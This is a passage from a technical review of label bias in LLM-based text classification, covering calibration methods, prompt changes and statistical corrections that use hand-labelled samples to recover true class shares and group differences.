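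The content-free methods failed mainly because they underestimated the offset. In the 38 worst cases, Guo and Yuan compared the log-odds for content-free inputs with the average for real inputs. Contextual calibration never worked when the content-free value was less than 55% of the real average (0 of 18), but it worked in four cases out of five when the value was at least 80%. For example, if the real average is 5 and "N/A" gives 2.5, moving the cut-off to 2.5 still leaves most inputs above it. Guo and Yuan also tried scoring whole labels with length normalization on 15 collapsed cases, and it repaired none of them.

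Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, report a less favourable result for batch calibration. In their September 2026 benchmark, models classify short stretches of computer logs by whether they contain an anomaly, and half of the stretches do. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the predictions more balanced across prompts with no examples, fixed examples and retrieved examples. This may be partly because subtracting the average score guarantees an even split only when the scores are spread fairly symmetrically around it.

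*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) reports the worst recent result for content-free inputs. It covers five zero-shot systems, including the commercial decision model Jev and two Qwen3.5 models. On financial sentiment and hate speech, contextual calibration lowered every system's macro-F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points. On three other datasets, it changed the score by at most 2.7 points, except for one loss of 9.8 points.

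None of these tests covers the large frontier models of late 2026. The evidence is about small open models and Jev.

### Should an unbiased model use every label equally?

All these methods rely on an assumption about how a model without a preference would behave, usually that it would favour no label. Contextual calibration assumes that the model would give every label the same probability for a content-free input. Batch calibration and prior matching with equal targets assume that it would give every label the same average probability over the real inputs, but either assumption can be false.

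A content-free input often has a correct answer. "N/A" is not positive or negative financial news, so a good classifier should label it neutral. Suppose it gives "neutral" 0.90 and "positive" 0.05. The correction divides later probabilities by these, so a real sentence with "neutral" at 0.90 and "positive" at 0.07 scores 1.0 and 1.4, and a neutral sentence is labelled positive. This probably explains some of the damage that Iqbal and colleagues saw, since 59.5% of the sentences in the financial development data are neutral, but they didn't test this explanation. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem with pairs of texts. If both texts are "N/A", the second does follow from the first, so the model is right to give that answer a high probability, but the correction then penalises the answer for every pair.

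Real inputs avoid this trap but bring in the class balance. Take 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and a model with no label bias at all. Its log-odds for "hateful" average +2 for hateful posts and −2 for the rest, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The average over all the posts is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6, and batch calibration makes that the new cut-off:

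| Cut-off | tpr | fpr | Reported share (truly 10%) | tpr − fpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.977 | 0.023 | 11.8% | 0.95 |
| −1.6 (batch calibration) | 0.9998 | 0.345 | 41.0% | 0.66 |

Hate speech is rare, so the model seldom chooses the label "hateful." The correction treats this as a bias against the word and raises the label's probability. The total is then four times too high, and a difference between groups would shrink by about a third, compared with a twentieth without the correction.

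Prior matching can avoid this because the user can set any target, including 10%. But a researcher who is trying to find out how common hate speech is doesn't know what target to set. With unlabelled data alone, they can't tell whether a model outputs "no" 90% of the time because of a preference for that label or because "no" is the correct label for 90% of the texts.

### Separate corrections for separate groups

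A researcher who compares two groups may want to fit the correction separately within each, for example because the groups use different vocabulary. Prior matching with equal targets then makes the average probability 0.5 in each group, so the difference between the averages is exactly zero, whatever the true difference. The difference is also zero with any other target that is the same for both groups. This result and the figures below follow from the formula, not from an experiment.

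Prior matching may or may not change the hard labels. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are truly "yes", and the model separates the classes well, giving a "yes" probability of 0.98 to every true "yes" and 0.02 to every true "no". The average in group A is 0.596. To bring it down to 0.5, prior matching lowers the 0.98 to about 0.83 and the 0.02 to about 0.002. No label changes, because 0.83 is still above one half. In group B, prior matching raises the probabilities, again without changing a label, so the hard labels still show the full 20-point difference between the groups.

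A model that separates the classes poorly might have log-odds that average +0.5 for a true "yes" and −0.5 for a true "no", with the same bell-shaped spread as before. With a cut-off of 0 in both groups, the reported contrast is 7.7 points, which is the usual attenuation. Correcting each group separately reduces it to less than one point.

The effect depends on where the new cut-off falls. When the classes form two distant clusters of scores, the cut-off moves within the gap between them and few inputs change labels. If the scores form a single cluster instead, each group's cut-off falls in the middle of that group's scores and splits the group roughly in half. The cut-off can also move into a cluster when the two overlap slightly and one class is rare, as in the example of the 1,000 posts, where it moved into the edge of the larger cluster.

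A correction fitted to both groups together, or to content-free inputs with the same prompt, gives both groups the same cut-off and doesn't cause this problem. But it can't correct a label preference that differs between the groups.

### Estimating the class shares instead

Other methods try to estimate each label's true share instead of assuming that the shares are equal. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method for language models in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*. It uses only a few unlabelled inputs from the task. Iqbal and colleagues tested a simple version based on expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between two estimates until they are consistent with each other.

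EM needs a starting point, the class shares that the model's probabilities already take for granted. A classifier trained on labelled data has the shares in its training set. A zero-shot model has none, so Iqbal and colleagues use its average prediction on a development set of unlabelled inputs, which they call the implicit prior, π̂(y). For new data with unknown shares q(y), the two steps are:

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) × [q(y)/π̂(y)] / Σ p(k | x) × [q(k)/π̂(k)]

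q(y) = average of p′(y | x) over the new inputs

Suppose the implicit prior is 50% "yes", and the model gives 300 of 1,000 new posts a "yes" probability of 0.8 and the other 700 a probability of 0.2. Counting hard labels gives 30%, and averaging the probabilities gives 38%. EM first replaces the 50% prior with 38%, which lowers every post's "yes" probability and brings the average down to 31%. With repeated steps, the estimate converges to 16.7%. This agrees with the formula for the reported share. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that are correct for evenly split data imply a tpr of 0.8 and an fpr of 0.2, and 0.8 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.30.

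Unlike batch calibration, EM doesn't force the groups' estimated shares to be alike. If another group has 360 high-scoring posts per 1,000, EM estimates its share at 26.7%. The 6-point difference in the counts becomes 10 points, which undoes the attenuation. These figures are also derived. All of this holds only if the model's scores within each class have the same distribution in the old and new data, and its probabilities are correct for the implicit prior.

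The second assumption fails when a model has a label bias. On financial sentiment, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0%, but the true share was 59.5%. On hate speech, Jev and two similar models put 44% to 58% on the hate class, which made up 30.9% of the posts. EM uses the biased average as its baseline and corrects only departures from it.

The results fit this account. Iqbal and colleagues resampled labelled test sets to create 50 different class mixes for each of five datasets, then measured Jev's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. EM lowered the error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, but made no significant difference on the other three datasets. When the class mix stayed the same, EM changed the error by at most 0.4 points on the first two datasets, so it was correcting the shift and leaving the label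 bias in place.

Giving EM the true class shares as its starting point increased the error. On financial sentiment, Jev's error under shift was 0.107 without a correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true shares. EM also reduced the error much less without labelled data than with it. On hate speech, EM alone reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.254, while a version that first recalibrated the probabilities on about 1,900 labelled posts reduced it to 0.071.

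Those tests are an easy case for EM because resampling changes only how common each class is. In real data, the posts themselves usually change too. Calibration error also differs from error in totals or contrasts. In an exploratory check on North Carolina voters, Pipal and colleagues calibrated race probabilities against voters' reported race. With the calibrated probabilities, BIRDiE's estimates of the party and age gaps were further from the truth than with the original BISG probabilities, with or without a language model's answers.

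### Corrections that use labelled examples

With some labelled data, a program can choose the weights by checking the results. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, define COBias as the average gap in accuracy between two classes:

COBias = average of |acc_i − acc_j| over all pairs of classes

The method searches for a weight between 0 and 1 for each label that lowers a combination of COBias and the overall error rate on labelled data. A third term rewards agreement between the predicted and true members of each class. The search tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.

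When Llama 2 13B sorted 5,000 news articles into four topics, it labelled only 19% of the 1,240 technology articles correctly and labelled 822 of them "business". The correction raised accuracy on technology articles to 84% but lowered accuracy on business articles from 97% to 85%. The model assigned "technology" to 246 articles before the correction and 1,242 after it, close to the true count of 1,240. Across seven datasets, with one example in the prompt, the correction raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 69.2% and reduced COBias from 40.5 to 14.3 points.

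Equal accuracy on every class can be a poor goal, though. With GPT-2 XL on a two-label task, the correction reduced COBias from 82.4 to 7.1 points, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.8%. The model had gone from giving nearly everything one label to guessing evenly. Equal accuracies don't guarantee correct totals either. A classifier that labels 85% of each of two classes correctly would put 22% of items in a class whose true share is 10%.

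Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Reif and Schwartz trained small add-on weights for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 16 labelled examples per task. This improved performance far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did and made accuracy more even across classes, but RSD remained relatively high and the average label probabilities became more lopsided. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B in a similar way. With 500 labels, its macro-F1 rose by between 3.1 and 21.9 points across the five datasets, though part of the gain on financial sentiment arose because the prompt format had lowered the original model's score.

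Training on other data can also create a preference. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with add-on weights trained on 2,676 synthetic decisions. Iqbal and colleagues found that it labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences from financial news "positive", compared with 159 for the original model. Recall on neutral sentences fell from 0.64 to 0.36.

### When the service returns no probabilities

All of the calibration methods need a probability for each label, and many commercial services return only text. Jev returns probabilities, but it rounds them to two decimals, and some are exactly zero. It gave the correct label a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. Reweighting cannot correct these cases, because zero times any weight is still zero. Zeros are a worse problem in the content-free baseline, because the user has to divide by them. Iqbal and colleagues found that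 Jev's correction weights differed by up to six orders of magnitude.

A user can estimate the probabilities by asking the model the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers are "yes", the estimate is 0.7, and the user can change that input's label to "no" by setting the cut-off above 0.7. But this method can fail when the bias is strongest, because the model may answer "yes" all 20 times for most inputs, giving them the same estimate and no basis for ranking them.

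Correcting the label scores while a model writes its answer requires access to the model, and it did little in the one test covered here. Guo and Yuan tried it with three diffusion models under 96 conditions, not all of which had collapsed, and counted only four repairs. Some answers also stopped being labels. When the labels were "light" and "dark", the share of LLaDA's replies that contained neither word rose from 1% to 23%.

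## Do changes to the prompt help?

A user who gets back only a label has no probabilities to adjust, but can still change the prompt. Researchers have added examples, definitions, an "I don't know" option and statements of how common a category is. They have also changed the words the model can answer with and let it reason before answering.

A change to the prompt can correct a total without making the model any better at telling the categories apart. The true positive rate (tpr) and the false positive rate (fpr) help to show whether the model has improved. If the change only makes the model more or less likely to choose a label, the two rates rise or fall together, as they do when a user moves a cut-off. If the tpr rises and the fpr falls, the model has become better at the task.

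### Stating how common the category is

A stated base rate mostly just moves the preference. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open models, and versions of them with further training as assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. One sentence in the prompt put the share of AI texts at 20%, 50% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

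ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

A text with equally strong evidence for both answers should then go from a 20% chance of being AI-written to an 80% chance. The original models shifted less than this, and most of the assistant versions shifted more. If a model shifts by 4 instead of 2.77, the same text goes from 12% to 88%.

The sentence hardly changed how well the answers separated human texts from AI texts. The separation was poor either way, and human texts often got more AI-like ratings than the AI texts. Laubrock found that the order of the two options also moved the cut-off.

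A stated base rate therefore works like a cut-off that the user can set only roughly. Like a target in prior matching, it can help only someone who already knows roughly how common the category is. Stating different rates for two groups would be worse, because the labels would then tend to show a difference even if none exists.

### Three models and four prompts

Kotte's June 2026 audit tested whether general instructions can correct a model's errors. It ran Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all with 7 billion parameters, with four different prompts on six sets of tweets, labelled for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The neutral prompt only asked for one label from a list. The safety prompt described the model as deeply committed to safety, fairness and avoiding harm. The third prompt told the model that it was a deterministic text-classification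 function, and the fourth let it reason briefly before answering.

With the neutral prompt, the models made opposite errors. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Mistral missed 5% of hateful tweets but flagged 60% of the harmless ones as hate speech, and Qwen missed 7% and flagged 53%. The errors also depended on the task. When classifying offensive language, Mistral missed 31% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so it would overcount offensive tweets only if they made up less than about 35% of the total.

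The table shows the share of tweets that each model put in two of the categories. The true shares were 43.0% for hate speech and 67.5% for opposition to abortion.

| Prompt | Hate speech, Zephyr | Hate speech, Mistral | Hate speech, Qwen | Opposes abortion, Zephyr | Opposes abortion, Mistral | Opposes abortion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
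| Safety | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| "Function" | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

As mentioned earlier, Zephyr's total for hate speech with the neutral prompt is exactly correct because its misses and false alarms cancel out. The published rates imply 68 of each, so only 147 of the 215 tweets it labeled hateful were hateful. If its error rates were the same in two groups, its labels would preserve about 45% of a real difference between them. Under the same assumption, Mistral's labels would preserve 35%, even though its total is 32 percentage points too high.

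With reasoning, Zephyr classified individual tweets more accurately, but its total became less accurate. The share of hateful tweets it missed fell from 32% to 20%, while the reported total implies that false alarms fell only slightly, from 24% to about 22%. Misses and false alarms therefore no longer cancelled out, and the total rose to 47.0%. A researcher who chose the prompt with the most accurate total would have chosen the one that classified tweets less accurately.

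The effect of the safety and "function" prompts looks more like a shift in label preference. Both prompts made all three models use the hate-speech label less often, which brought Mistral and Qwen closer to the true rate and took Zephyr further from it. Kotte doesn't give both error rates for every prompt, so this is only the most likely interpretation.

With all four prompts, the models underestimated the total for opposition to abortion, by 14 to 43 points. With the neutral prompt, they fell 24 to 40 points short, and much of the shortfall went to the label "none", for tweets that take no side. The safety prompt made this worse for Mistral but slightly better for Qwen, while reasoning did the reverse. There were only 280 tweets, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

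Kotte calls this neutrality bias and suspects that training models to be agreeable makes them avoid strong labels. But the annotators may also have used a rule for what counts as opposition that the prompt didn't state. The audit's results fit both explanations. The audit also covers only small models from 2023 and 2024, so its error rates don't carry over to current frontier models.

### When the model doesn't know

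Some answers of "no" may really mean that the model has no idea. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, the same factual questions in two forms. One form asked for yes or no. The other offered two statements, one equivalent to "yes" and the other to "no". Their measure compares the two forms:

negative bias = ½ (Δ for yes/no − Δ for statements)

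Δ is the accuracy on questions where "no" is the right answer minus the accuracy on questions where "yes" is the right answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" questions and 60% of the "yes" questions right when it answers yes or no, and 80% of each right when it chooses between statements. Δ is then 0.30 in the first format and 0 in the second, and the negative bias is half the difference, ½(0.30 − 0) = 0.15.

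The researchers had first tested what each model knew. Negative bias was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and there it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that these models use "no" as a shortcut when they don't know. (Many newer models lean towards "yes" instead, as the tests of 29 models on logical inference showed.)

Giving the model a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Adding an "Unanswerable" option also reduced it in most cases, though not for Mistral. However, this option also replaced some correct answers. On questions Qwen2.5 7B could answer, it switched 60% of its correct "no" answers to "Unanswerable", but only 9% of its correct "yes" answers. If it had started with equal numbers of each, 69% of the remaining answers would be "yes". GPT-4o switched far fewer, 7% of its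 correct "no" answers and 3% of its correct "yes" answers.

The "I don't know" option replaces some wrong labels with missing ones. Missing labels can also distort totals, as Claude Haiku's "Unknown" answers did with voters' race. The option is most useful if someone then labels the unanswered inputs by hand.

A smaller change was to offer "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", so that the model picks an option instead of answering with a bare "No". Except with Mistral, this usually reduced the bias towards "no" and raised the F1 score. Step-by-step reasoning increased this bias in most cases. It improved performance when the models chose between statements, but helped little or hurt when they answered yes or no.

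### Word, position and verdict

Researchers often check for a preference by asking a question and its opposite. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several reasons why the two answers can disagree. The study collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with various reasoning settings.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to "Do you approve?" and also 70% of the time to "Do you oppose?" It endorses the action 70% of the time when endorsing takes a "yes", and 30% of the time when endorsing takes a "no". The average is 50%, so the model is undecided, and the difference of 0.4 measures its pull towards "yes". To separate the word from its place in the list, Huang measured this difference with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂):

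pull of the word = ½ (d₁ + d₂)

pull of the position = ½ (d₁ − d₂)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. This splits into −0.70 for the word, a strong pull towards "no", and −0.21 for the position, a pull towards whatever came second. (Huang could decode fewer of Sonnet's answers than planned, so these figures are less certain than most.)

The third component, the verdict, is a preference for affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" cannot isolate it, because "yes" affirms in either order. Huang had the models answer A or B, and varied which letter meant affirming, which came first and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had looked nearly unbiased in the ordinary test, at −0.08, but with letters it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming, the largest of any model. The pull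 also appeared with numbers, symbols and other pairs of labels. With "yes" and "no", a pull against the word "yes" may have hidden it.

Using neutral letters as answer words should therefore help with a model like Sonnet 4.5, which had almost no bias towards either verdict, but could make the problem worse with a model like Luna, so no single change of answer words suits every model.

Reasoning had mixed effects here too. It moved Sonnet 4.5's result in the ordinary test 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the bias from position, but the bias from the word remained. Luna's bias towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its result in the ordinary test stayed at about −0.08, so that test did not detect the improvement. Requesting reasoning also does not guarantee that a model will produce it. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced none in 99% of calls.

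These pulls matter most when the model is nearly undecided. Huang models the probability of endorsing the action as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's own view, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with θ = 0 endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. By the same logic, a preference for a label would show up mainly on ambiguous texts, so a test on clear examples could miss it.

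Huang also tried three ways to get an answer that depends less on any one answer word:

- The model rates an action and its alternative separately, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and the difference between the average ratings gives its view.
- The model answers the question and its opposite, and the user averages the two results so that the pull cancels.
- The model writes its decision in its own words, and a second model turns the text into a label.

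Two transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the written decisions and never gave opposite labels when both found a clear decision. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings and 0.87 with the averaged answers. This is good evidence that the three methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but methods that rank cases identically can still give different totals. Moral dilemmas have no reference labels, so the study can't show that any of the methods is accurate.

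Each method has a drawback for classification. With a rating, the user has to decide where on the scale the category begins, and the total depends on that choice. Written decisions need a second model. Averaging opposite questions works only if the model's answers change when the question is reversed, and some models' answers don't. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested four small open models that, like Jev, return a probability for each option. Negating a yes/no question lowered the models' accuracy from above chance to about as far below it, as if the negation weren't there. If a model gives "yes" the same probability for both questions, the average is 0.5 for every text; with a probability of 0.8, for example, it is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

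### Fixed and retrieved examples

Labelled examples show the model how to apply the categories, but they can also introduce a new label bias. In the learning-style study, GPT-4o almost stopped using the label "Intuitive" when it was given examples. In the tests of Llama 2 and similar models, examples made accuracy more even across classes, up to a point.

Adding examples to the prompt can be very effective when the task follows a specialised rule. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) had models mark the words that convey relevant and accurate information in speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. Examples raised the F1 of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.385 to 0.782 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.620 to 0.817. Using the same examples in every prompt worked as well as choosing them for each passage.

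In TriCalRAG, the balanced benchmark of computer logs, the choice of examples strongly affected how often models reported anomalies. Patel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 22B on stretches of logs from four systems without examples, with two fixed examples, and with the three most similar past cases and their correct labels. Without examples, Mistral called at least 98.7% of the stretches anomalous on three of the four systems. With the fixed examples, both models instead called too few stretches anomalous on two systems, only 1.6% in one case. With retrieved cases, the share called anomalous was between 15% and 85% in seven of the eight combinations of model and system, compared with two without examples.

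A balanced total doesn't show that the labels are right. Patel and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 once on the same benchmark. Because exactly half of the 150 stretches from each system are anomalous, its error rates follow from the published totals and F1 scores:

| System | Prompt | Called anomalous (truly 50%) | tpr | fpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | No examples | 92% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | Retrieved cases | 57% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
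| Thunderbird | No examples | 86% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| | Retrieved cases | 59% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| HDFS | No examples | 11% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| | Retrieved cases | 24% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| OpenStack | No examples | 18% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | Retrieved cases | 17% | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On BGL and Thunderbird, retrieval removed most of the false alarms without losing any anomalies. On HDFS, it mostly shifted Haiku's preference between labels. The total got closer to 50%, but Haiku became no better at telling anomalies from normal logs, and its labels would preserve less of a difference between groups (3% instead of 9%). On OpenStack, misses and false alarms both fell, but the total hardly changed and stayed far too low.

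Perhaps no prompt would help on HDFS. Its reference labels apply to whole blocks of data, whose log lines can be scattered, but the models received only five consecutive lines and may have lacked the evidence they needed.

The test itself could also partly explain the successes on the other systems. Patel and colleagues excluded the stretch being classified from the search but could not rule out near-duplicates, whose labels a model could copy. The retrieved cases also seem to come from the same collection, in which half the stretches are anomalous, so they may have given the model the right base rate. Anomalies are much rarer in real logs, where a balanced set of past cases could lead a model to overcount them.

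### Written definitions

A model may classify text by a category's name rather than by the definition given in the prompt. Azizi and colleagues tested models that take a short name and a written definition for each option. On three ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, one model was 85% accurate with names and definitions and 86% accurate with names alone. It could use the definitions, since it was 80% accurate when the names were replaced with A and B. But when the researchers gave each definition the name of a different category, accuracy fell to 14%, so the model was following the names. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) also found that names can override definitions, including when there are more than two options.

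This is a different fault from label bias, because the model is applying the wrong rule.

Neutral label names can help if the rule is only in the definition. Azizi and colleagues wrote support tickets and rules for handling them, such as escalating when a customer on a certain plan asks for a refund. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised accuracy from 74% to 89% for the model above, from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 72% to 88% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 51% because it gave the same answer to almost every ticket. A strong preference for one letter seems the more likely reason, since its accuracy was about 84% when the researchers swapped the letters. They instead take the result as a sign that Llama couldn't do the task.

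One of the four models, VON, is unaffected by the options' names because its software gives it only the definitions and adds the names to the answer afterwards. Altering the other three models' software to do the same stopped them reacting to names too. With this change, the first model's accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on the tickets but fell from 85% to 81% on the ordinary tasks, where the names had been useful. Users of other models can at least check whether names affect the answers by asking the same question twice, changing only the names.

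### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Some categories need little explanation. In Meher's test on terrorist incidents, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 for bombings, about as high as that of classifiers trained on thousands of labelled incidents. Other categories depend on rules that the annotators followed but that aren't in the label.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, a November 2026 study, replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, using the papers' own definitions. Jev scored lower on 34 of 46 test sets, and the researchers attributed the lower score mainly to unstated conventions on 18 of those 34. For example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and assigned it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels.

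Stating the conventions recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. The researchers added 65 sentences describing conventions to the original questions, which raised scores by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). A full search for better questions raised them by 14.4 points. That search did much more than reword a prompt, because it used 500 labelled training examples plus more for validation and fitted a small statistical model to Jev's answers. Deleting the sentences about conventions from the improved questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

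Unstated conventions may therefore explain less of the shortfall than the count of 18 suggests. A language model drafted the list of causes and one of the researchers checked it, with only moderate to good agreement. It is also possible that the conventions do matter but a sentence conveys them poorly.

Leaving a rule out of the prompt can be a problem even if the model follows the prompt perfectly. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks, the written instructions that tell annotators what counts as a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. Another has no minimum size and includes violent events. Labour strikes count in one codebook but not in another. If the prompt only asks whether an article describes a protest, the number of articles labelled as protests depends on which definition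 the model applies.

Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect an outcome such as votes. In the simulation, peaceful protests raised the outcome slightly and violent ones lowered it sharply, but the codebook left out violence. The estimated effect was wrong even after a correction based on 1,000 human labels, because the human annotators had followed the same incomplete codebook. A more accurate model made the estimate more precise but did not remove the error.

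## Can a sample of human labels recover the true totals and differences?

A researcher can label a few hundred of the texts by hand and use the disagreements between those labels and the model's to correct the totals and differences. This works even when the model returns only hard labels. The main methods differ in what they assume about the model's errors, and one popular method can make a comparison between groups much worse.

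### Three corrections on one dataset

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts from each of two cities and wants to know what share are complaints about public transport. The true shares are 30% in city A and 20% in city B. A model with a true positive rate (tpr) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (fpr) of 0.1 in both cities labels 31% and 24% of the posts as complaints, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7. The researcher draws 200 posts at random from each city and labels them by hand. By chance, the sample from city A has a higher share of complaints than the city's full set of posts.

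| | City A | City B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled by hand | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Complaints, according to the researcher | 70 (35%) | 40 (20%) | 110 |
| Complaints that the model found | 56 | 32 | 88 |
| Other posts that the model flagged | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Share that the model flagged | 34.5% | 24% | |

Adjusted counts, which Forman described, solve the formula for the reported share backwards:

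true share = (reported share − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

The sample gives a tpr of 88/110 = 0.8 and an fpr of 29/290 = 0.1. The estimate is (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30% for city A and (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20% for city B.

Slope correction adjusts the difference directly. In the hand-labelled sample, the difference between the cities is 34.5 − 24 = 10.5 points in the model's labels and 15 points in the human labels, so the attenuation slope is 10.5/15 = 0.7. Dividing the 7-point difference in the full collection by 0.7 gives 10 points. A slope from one pair of small samples would normally be far too noisy, so researchers estimate it from many comparisons. The version that Yeste and Rosso use leaves the overall total unchanged. The corrected shares here are therefore 32.5% and 22.5%, and their average is still 27.5%, which is too high.

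Prediction-powered inference adds the model's mean error on the hand-labelled cases to its estimate for the whole collection:

estimate = average model label over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the hand-labelled texts

The corrected estimate is 31 + (35 − 34.5) = 31.5% for city A and 24 + (20 − 24) = 20% for city B. Using the human labels alone would have given 35% for city A. The correction is more accurate because the model flagged 34.5% of the sample but only 31% of all posts, which indicates that the sample contains unusually many complaints.

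So far the error rates have been the same in both cities. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the model wrongly flags 20% of the other posts in city A, perhaps because people there mention buses more often.

| Estimate | City A | City B | Difference | Difference if city A's fpr is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Model's labels | 31% | 24% | 7 | 14 |
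| Human labels alone | 35% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| Adjusted counts | 30% | 20% | 10 | 21.4 |
| Slope correction | 32.5% | 22.5% | 10 | 12.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 31.5% | 20% | 11.5 | 12 |

Adjusted counts now give an estimate more than double the true difference. The extra false alarms in city A have already widened the measured difference to 14 points, and dividing by a pooled tpr − fpr of 0.66 widens it to about 21 points. Prediction-powered inference avoids this because it measures the error in each city separately.

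Adjusted counts could also use separate error rates for each city, but those rates are imprecise. City A's false positive rate is calculated from 130 posts, so it could easily come out at 23.5% instead of 20%. The adjusted estimate for city A would then be 25.7% instead of 30%.

The methods also need different samples. Prediction-powered inference in this simple form needs a random sample from each group. Adjusted counts can use labelled cases with a different prevalence, as long as the model's error rates within each class are the same there. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) gives the example of a virus that is becoming resistant to an antibody treatment. Laboratories have tested older samples for resistance, and a classifier predicts it in new ones. Prevalence may differ between the old and new samples, but the classifier's scores within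 each class must have the same distribution in both, as with EM. If the classifier scores a new resistant strain differently from the older ones, this assumption fails and the corrected prevalence is wrong.

### Giving every text a known chance of selection

Researchers often don't want a simple random sample. If complaints are rare, for instance, they may prefer to check more of the posts that the model flagged. Design-based supervised learning allows this, provided that every text has a known probability, above zero, of being selected for human labelling. It replaces each text's outcome with

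ỹ = g + (S/p)(y − g)

Here g is the predicted human label, y is the human label, p is the probability that a text is selected for human labelling, and S is 1 for texts that a person labelled and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a researcher labels 100 of 10,000 texts at random, so that p is 0.01. A text without a human label keeps its prediction, say 0.8. If a person labels a text with the same prediction "no", its value becomes 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8) = −79.2. This is far below 0, the lowest possible label, because the text represents 100 texts, but the average over the whole collection is correct in expectation. If the researcher instead samples 5% of the flagged texts and 1% of the others, the weights are 20 for the flagged texts and 100 for the others.

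The researcher then uses these values in a regression or a comparison of groups as if they were the true outcomes. The method fails if some texts have no chance of being selected for human labeling. For example, if people label only the texts that are difficult for the model, the sample can't be used to measure the model's errors on easy texts.

The prediction g usually comes from a small statistical model that learns to predict human labels from the language model's labels and other facts about the text. The researcher divides the texts into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part using human labels from the other four, so that a text's own human label doesn't influence its prediction. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If g is the language model's label and every text has the same chance of selection, the average of these values is the prediction-powered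 estimate.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and found that uncorrected labels could bias an analysis even when 90% of them were correct. Fang and colleagues list free software for both approaches, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R. The dsl package can also correct an analysis that uses the model's labels to assign people to groups. BIRDiE, the method for estimating racial gaps, needs no hand-labelled cases because it uses census figures about names and places.

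### Manifestos, news and nine languages

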